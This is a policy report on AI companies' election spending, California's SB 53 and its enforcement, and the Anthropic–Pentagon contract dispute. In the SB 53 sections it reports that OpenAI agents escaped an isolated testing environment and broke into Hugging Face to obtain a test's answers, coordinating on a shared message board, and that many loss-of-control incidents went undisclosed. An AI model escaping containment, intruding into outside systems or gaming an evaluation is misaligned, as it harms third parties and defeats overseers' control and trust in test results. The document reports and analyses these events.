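Published totals for AI spending on the race range from $9.7 million to about $27 million. The lowest, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, runs only to early June, before most of the advertising. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million covers the whole campaign but counts only the two networks. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts every super PAC on the safety side, including Larsen's You Can Push Back.

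| Spender | Position | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | $8 million |
| Public First's super PACs | For Bores | $13 million to $15 million |
| Larsen's super PAC and smaller groups | For Bores | $4 million to $6 million |
| All AI-related groups | Both | $27 million |

The lower figure for Public First comes from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* and is consistent with Sledge's total, while the higher figure comes from later reporting. A separate tally in White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) supports the grand total. It puts combined spending on this race and the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races at $105.6 million, and subtracting her figures for the two Senate races leaves about $27 million for New York.

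The money against Bores came largely from investors and from OpenAI's president, and Anthropic's own gifts could not legally pay for advertisements in his favour. Headlines and Lasher himself were therefore imprecise in describing this as spending by two AI companies.

### Whether the money beat Bores

On election night, Lasher had 40,106 votes and Bores had 35,822 (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026, *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race*). Bores would have won if 2,143 of Lasher's voters, about 2 per cent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Advertising worth $8 million could plausibly move that many people, especially in a primary, where voters can't rely on party labels. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in a 2018 paper and found that campaign contact and advertising had about zero effect, on average, on whom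 people chose in general elections, but they found more evidence of persuasion in primaries.

But Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so any effect of advertising would have helped him too. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, said in Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. He thinks the backlash carried Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin is an ally of Bores on AI policy, and a candidate's support usually grows during a campaign. Even so, the attacks gave a little-known legislator national attention.

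Lasher also had strengths unrelated to AI. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) describes him as retiring congressman Jerry Nadler's chosen successor, with the support of Governor Kathy Hochul. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help him. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to win. The evidence is too thin to say that AI money decided the race in either direction.

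Leading the Future's spending may have changed which supporter of AI regulation won the seat, but it did not produce a friendlier congressman. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on building data centres and said on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI company.

Bores was able to answer $8 million of advertising against him because other AI investors wanted him to win. A legislator who proposed a law that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers disliked might find nobody willing to pay for a reply.

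### The general election

The day before the election results came in, White counted about $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. About a third of that went to Bores's primary. By late October, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Other groups and late spending account for the rest of the $79 million.

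Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. White reports in her guide that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races, but her figure includes the much larger crypto groups and counts close primaries as competitive.

AI super PACs lost their largest bet on a competitive general election race. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. White puts the figure at $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Stan also cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

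The safety side had mixed results too. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat. Public First also spent $960,000 in a primary to help Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who won the nomination but lost in November.

These losses are limited evidence about how AI money affects elections. Democrats won heavily across the country, and many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. The networks had also put most of their general election money into safe seats, where it could not have changed the outcome.

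Public opinion probably made the networks more cautious. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. More than fifty groups joined QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign asking candidates to refuse Leading the Future's money. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the candidate. A rival group that wants stricter regulation commissioned that poll. People who dislike AI money when a pollster mentions it also may not think of it when they vote. Rogelberg cites a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance.

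AI super PACs were also spending on state elections, where fewer reporters follow the money. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) connects this spending to the states' lead on AI regulation. A federal total of $79 million therefore leaves out some of the races that most affect the laws developers currently face.

### Payments through Delaware companies

American Mission and Think Big, the Republican and Democratic arms of Leading the Future, paid more than 90 per cent of their money to two companies with no other known federal clients. Summit Ridge Media Group worked for American Mission, and Lantern Production Consultants worked for Think Big. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Each gave a mail centre in Nevada as its address, and neither had a website.

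In its complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, Campaign Legal Center argues that these companies were only passing money on. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees, an unlikely range for a new firm. If the companies did not do the work themselves, the super PACs had to name the businesses that did. By late October, $17.4 million had gone through Summit Ridge and $21.3 million through Lantern, according to figures from The Intercept in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

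The arrangement hides which suppliers received the money, but voters could still learn that Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman gave it. Without the suppliers' names, it is harder for outsiders to check whether a super PAC is independent. If the same consultant plans advertising for both a candidate and the super PAC supporting that candidate, the two may be coordinating, which would remove the legal basis for the super PAC's unlimited spending.

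Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. Its suppliers may want to stay anonymous to avoid losing other clients, since a public link to a group whose donors support Trump could hurt a Democratic consultant. Campaign Legal Center itself suggested that some suppliers might not want to be identified. That motive would explain the secrecy even if there was no coordination, but it would not make the secrecy lawful.

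In October the commission lacked the quorum it needs to act on the complaint. The law lets a complainant sue if the commission does nothing for 120 days, but a lawsuit takes time and the election is over. The missing quorum is a sign of weakness in the state's defences, since it protects every political group that breaks the disclosure rules. The payments are a sign about this network in particular. They are a better sign than the size of its fund, because many industries spend heavily on elections, but few super PACs send nearly all their money through a company created for the purpose.

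### Legislators who never propose a bill

Before the primary, Bores warned that the campaign against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". If the signal works, its main effect is that legislators don't write bills they otherwise would have written. Election losses would not show that the signal had failed. Halden, the hypothetical benefits supplier, likewise had the most power in the year when no legislator proposed an audit.

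Matthew Crenson studied this kind of silence in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson found little sign that the company had lobbied against regulation in Gary. The company's reputation for power seemed enough to keep the subject off the agenda. The towns differed in other ways, but comparing similar places is still one of the few ways to detect when a decision was never made.

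"The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions" (2013), by the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, models how an interest group can gain influence by threatening to fund a candidate's opponent unless the candidate supports its position. If the candidate gives in, the group never has to spend the money, so recorded contributions show only a small part of its influence. The model predicts that groups with narrow interests will give mainly to candidates who are far ahead, and data on House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit this prediction. The AI networks' preference for safe seats in the general election also fits it.

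A simpler explanation for spending on safe seats is that donors want access. In a 2016 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local constituents. All the constituents were donors, but the group told only a random subset of the offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew. In The Intercept's discussion, Sledge suggested that the AI networks might want a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation. That would work if the winners were grateful, even if the spending scared no one else.

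Research on legislators' votes gives less support to the idea that money controls them. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about forty studies in "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003). In roughly three-quarters of the results, contributions either had no statistically significant effect on votes or had the opposite of the expected effect. These studies mostly concern direct contributions, which the law caps, and they cover only bills that reached a vote, so they can't detect cases where a threat stopped a bill earlier.

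"Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy" (2021), by Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines, examines state policy after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision struck down bans on independent election spending by corporations. About half the states had such bans. Those states then adopted more business-friendly policies than comparable states that had never had a ban, but their policies with little effect on corporations did not change in the same way. This is good evidence that the freedom to spend can shift policy, but it does not establish whether the shift came from legislators' fear of corporate spending, their gratitude for it, or different people winning office.

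The limited evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that super PAC spending does not deter legislators. Lasher promised to pursue AI regulation immediately after seeing what happened to Bores. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won a state Senate race. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had established Fairshake's reputation, returned to the Senate even though crypto groups spent $64 million against him. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage depended on legislators' fear, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

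But Lasher, Fiefia and Brown had all taken a public position before the money arrived. A threat would work on newer or more cautious legislators, who don't give interviews about the bills they decided against. There is also money left for another threat. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million, and crypto groups had spent about $170 million of a roughly $260 million fund, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

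Fear of Leading the Future may stop a legislator from writing a new AI law, but it can't help with the group's central aim, which is national rules that override state laws. Congress would have to pass those rules, which requires willing majorities in both houses, and so far the group has not managed to elect them.

Outsiders could test for deterrence when state legislatures meet in 2027 by counting the members who introduce or co-sponsor AI safety bills. If that number falls most in states where the super PACs spent heavily, and the number for other technology bills does not fall, deterrence would be a likely explanation. The count would be most informative for members who had previously supported AI safety bills and faced a competitive primary, because they have the most to fear from an opponent with $8 million.

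## California's SB 53: companies shaping and obeying the law that binds them

California's legislators passed a law for frontier developers despite whatever fear campaign money inspires. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers had spent two years arguing over it and a stricter earlier bill, and now they have to obey it. The law's history gives some evidence of how far companies can influence a rule and whether it binds them afterwards.

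### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that such a model did not cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Before training began, they would have needed a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

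Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, regardless of how they were used, and that this might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. He then asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower protection bill until July 2025, when amendments turned it into a transparency bill. According to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, those amendments drew on the group's recommendations.

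*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the new approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, started out closer to SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it close to SB 53.

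| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
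| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law also bans misleading statements about those risks and about whether the company is following its framework.

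The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection.

### What the developers asked for

Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 to oppose SB 1047. He argued that frontier AI was a matter for Congress and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after Wiener accepted many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight members of Congress from California also intervened against the bill, a move that *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual.

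| Developer | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favoured it | Endorsed it in September 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed it, partly to protect openly released models | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step |
| Google | Opposed it | Belonged to trade groups that lobbied against it |
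| xAI | Elon Musk said California should probably pass it | Took no prominent position |

Kwon has denied that OpenAI opposed SB 53, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against it. In a public letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. This would have kept the bill but exempted OpenAI from much of it. The final law allows the state to accept a federal standard in place of its own, but only for incident reports, which is far less than OpenAI requested.

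Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, had proposed a more ambitious trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under his plan, developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government licenses. In return, people harmed by somebody's misuse of a model could not sue its developer. Ball wanted several such bodies to compete, with safeguards against a race to the lowest standard. The risk is that a developer would both choose its inspector and gain legal protection.

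### Capture, compromise or correction

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture starts from a stated public interest, which for Wiener was preventing catastrophic harm. Between the two bills, the duty on developers changed from preventing such harm to publishing a plan and following it, which most developers preferred. Companies also lobbied openly for weaker rules, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after this lobbying.

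It's harder to show that the shift was against the public interest. Newsom's objection to cost thresholds had some merit. Ball argued in 2025 that thresholds based on a model's size soon go out of date and that regulating the company makes more sense. SB 53 partly did this by adding a revenue test. An enforceable law that passes may also protect people better than a stricter one that the governor vetoes.

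An attack in July 2026 was an unplanned test of what California gave up. OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

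SB 53 mostly requires developers to report a loss of control only after it has killed or injured someone. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt, because its definition of a reportable incident included models acting on their own and failures of a developer's controls, if these clearly raised the risk of critical harm. On this point, at least, SB 53 protects the public less than SB 1047 would have. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

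That still doesn't make it capture, which would require evidence that a developer asked for the narrower definition, such as a draft it supplied or a letter that legislators followed. On present evidence, SB 53 as a whole looks like a compromise that developers strongly influenced, and the revenue test was partly a correction. The narrower whistleblower protection comes closest to Carpenter's corrosive capture, because it weakened a check on the companies and its benefit to the public is hard to see.

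The later careers of the people who advised on the law don't change this conclusion much. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group and co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor, Michael Chen, now works in government, at the Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar's group published its recommendations in June 2025, before he joined Anthropic, and a later job is weak evidence about earlier advice.

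OpenAI changed sides after the Hugging Face attack. On 21 August 2026, it said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, with stronger cybersecurity throughout.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers because newcomers would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. George Stigler would have expected a leading company to ask for rules that hold back newcomers. However, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small start-up would escape them unless California lowered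 that threshold. An observer could learn more from what OpenAI says about the threshold in the next round of amendments than from its general support for stricter rules.

Legislators have also taken up the matter themselves. They questioned AI executives at a hearing in October 2026 and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

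### How companies reach policymakers

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of the channels through which AI companies influence policy. The researchers interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were seeking influence, and how. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. The researchers then counted the interviews in which each channel came up.

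| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that some problems and solutions get attention and others don't | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts measure what 17 people thought worth mentioning, so they cannot show that agenda-setting is twice as effective as status or that any company succeeded. But they do suggest that a search for lobbying alone would miss many of the ways companies may influence policy. In California, for example, the idea of relying on companies' published plans was popular with developers well before Wiener wrote it into SB 53, and no lobbying register would record that.

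A much larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), tested one of these channels, the supply of information. American agencies usually have to invite written comments before they issue a rule, and some scholars fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, checked a sample by hand, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

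Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. For a comment of typical length, the model predicts 2 or 3 citations from an individual, about 4 from a business, 7 from a trade association, 9 from a civil society group and nearly 10 from a university. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but 64 per cent of the research they cited from their own work had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

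Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. This is good evidence against that specific fear, but it doesn't show that companies have little influence. The study measured what commenters sent but did not test whether agencies acted on it. It also put all businesses in one group, so its results aren't specific to frontier developers. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Companies may be leaving the formal argument to them, and a company that can meet with officials may not need to cite legal sources in its comments.

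### Attempts to override state laws

Developers that disliked state laws could also ask the federal government to override them. This is called preemption, and Congress has the power to do it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted almost unanimously in July to remove the ban.

Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn to pass it through the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left the ban out. On 11 December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order instead. In it he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband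 funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked David Sacks and another adviser to draft a national law for Congress.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz favoured a national framework instead of differing state laws. Their best argument is that a developer releases the same model everywhere, and fifty sets of rules could conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws because it offered no federal standard in exchange. Several Republican governors also opposed it.

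Preemption by a vote in Congress can be legitimate, because voters can remove the members who supported it. It becomes a warning sign when it abolishes existing checks on a company without replacing them. Attaching it to a budget or defence bill is also a concern, because members who dislike preemption may not want to vote against the rest of the bill. This tactic failed in the Senate because members could vote on preemption separately, and almost nobody defended it.

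By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Meanwhile the states had gone further. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois alongside California and New York as states that have enacted frontier AI laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. Singer and colleagues argue that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. Much of the industry has spent heavily on this issue and had allies in the White House for nearly two years without getting the federal override it wanted most.

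### The first alleged violation

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, meaning it might help people carry out serious cyberattacks. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

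The Midas Project, the small watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the previous year, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. If so, the company had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 had made binding.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing and that the company's internal safety advisers agreed. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

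Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently. Both groups had been in conflict with OpenAI for months, so neither is neutral, but anyone can compare the framework with the safety report.

The dispute shows a weakness in the law's design, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the test and decided that it had passed. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could easily have clarified the wording before the release. Instead, it explained its reading in the report released with the model. This suggests carelessness more than defiance, though it would be bad if a company did this habitually.

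The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so The Midas Project could not itself take the question to court.

### Investigations after the Hugging Face attack

Officials responded much more strongly to the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 August 2026, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI demanding information. In the letter, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird (2026) complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Bird and Sunday are both Republicans,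 so the pressure did not come only from the president's opponents.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

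Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of knowingly developing dangerous models without enough safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

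The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had also been investigating AI companies since the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed subpoenas to both developers in October. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, and the agency intended to make senior executives testify, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The subpoenas are demands for evidence and don't establish that either company broke the law.

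| Authority | Action in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Sued OpenAI and Altman in June | Alleged harm to ChatGPT's users |
| At least eight states | Had sued OpenAI by mid-November | Chatbots' effects on children and adults |
| Fifteen states | Wrote to OpenAI in August | The Hugging Face attack |
| FTC | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October | Safety incidents, privacy and marketing |
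| California | Sued OpenAI in November | The Hugging Face attack and safety claims |

Bonta had a reason to avoid a confrontation with OpenAI, because his 2025 agreement with the company kept its headquarters in California. He sued it about a year later anyway, which is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI had not gained standby control over him.

He also relied on old, general laws. Xinhua describes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. These laws reached conduct that SB 53's reporting rule had missed, which gives some support to Dickinson (2026). *Law Proofing the Future* argues that statutes for specific technologies tend to entrench large companies and that general laws can usually deal with new harms.

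But under the general laws, the state learned how many incidents there had been only when it investigated after an attack on another company. With a broader reporting rule, it could have learned this earlier. The penalties are also small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per defendant, so a thousand violations by both OpenAI entities in the case would come to at most $5 million. Court orders to change the company's practices, or to surrender the profits from them, would matter far more.

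### When a lack of punishment is a warning

An unpunished violation can be much stronger evidence than lobbying that a company is escaping accountability. Suppose that 98 of 100 companies escaping accountability lobby on the laws that cover them, as do 95 of 100 accountable companies. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03. Suppose also that 30 of the first group have broken a clear rule without consequences, compared with 5 of the second. That ratio is 6. If an observer initially saw a 10 per cent chance that a company was escaping accountability, learning that it lobbied would barely change that estimate, while learning of an unpunished violation would raise it to 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but an unpunished violation is probably stronger evidence than lobbying in practice too.

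Breaking a law quietly also differs from challenging it in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025 to block a separate California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The lawsuit was aggressive, but it left the decision to a judge. A company that ignores a law without consequence has in practice exempted itself, with no say from voters or courts.

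Officials can have good reasons for not punishing a company, such as weak evidence, a small staff or a more serious case elsewhere. A fair test of enforcement therefore has to check several things before it treats inaction as a sign of power:

1. **Clarity.** The company could have known that its conduct broke the rule.
2. **Knowledge.** The authority had the evidence, or could have obtained it.
3. **Time.** The authority has had as long as similar investigations usually take.
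4. **Equal treatment.** Other companies that did the same thing faced the same response.
5. **Effect.** Any penalty or order changed what the company did.

The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation does not establish a clear violation, because OpenAI's reading of its own framework is arguable. The attorney general has known of the allegation since February, but ten months is not long for a first case under a new law. It would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI escaped punishment. Other developers could have learned how to read their own frameworks from a published decision, even one that cleared OpenAI. Because the state has refused to comment, outsiders cannot tell whether it found OpenAI innocent or neglected the case.

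The authorities had plenty of evidence on the Hugging Face attack and acted within four months. It is harder to judge whether they are treating companies equally. OpenAI says that other laboratories have the same problem, and the FTC's inquiry covers more than one company, but Bonta's suit names only OpenAI. None of these cases has reached a judgment, so nobody can yet say whether enforcement will have any effect.

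SB 53 will provide some further evidence from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents that companies report, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both sets of summaries will be anonymized and aggregated to protect trade secrets and whistleblowers. Outsiders will be able to see whether developers are reporting at all, but not whether a particular developer has stopped.

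## Anthropic and the Pentagon: when the state depends on a developer

Governments regulate AI developers and also buy from them, and a government that cannot do without a company's models is less free to confront it. In February 2026, the US Defense Department broke with Anthropic over two limits on military use of its Claude models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Six months later, a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

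### The contract and its two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a largely undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work while these terms were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

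In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth required a similar clause in all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

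A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two sides were arguing about who would set the limits rather than about any plan to do either.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how one company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

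The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all companies that do business with the military to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

### Two laws and two courts

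The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains why Anthropic had to sue twice. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review one kind of designation, but that court usually can't be the first to hear other claims.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
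| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin based her finding of retaliation largely on what officials had written. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms.

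Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government offered no evidence for this in court. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his powers.

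The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

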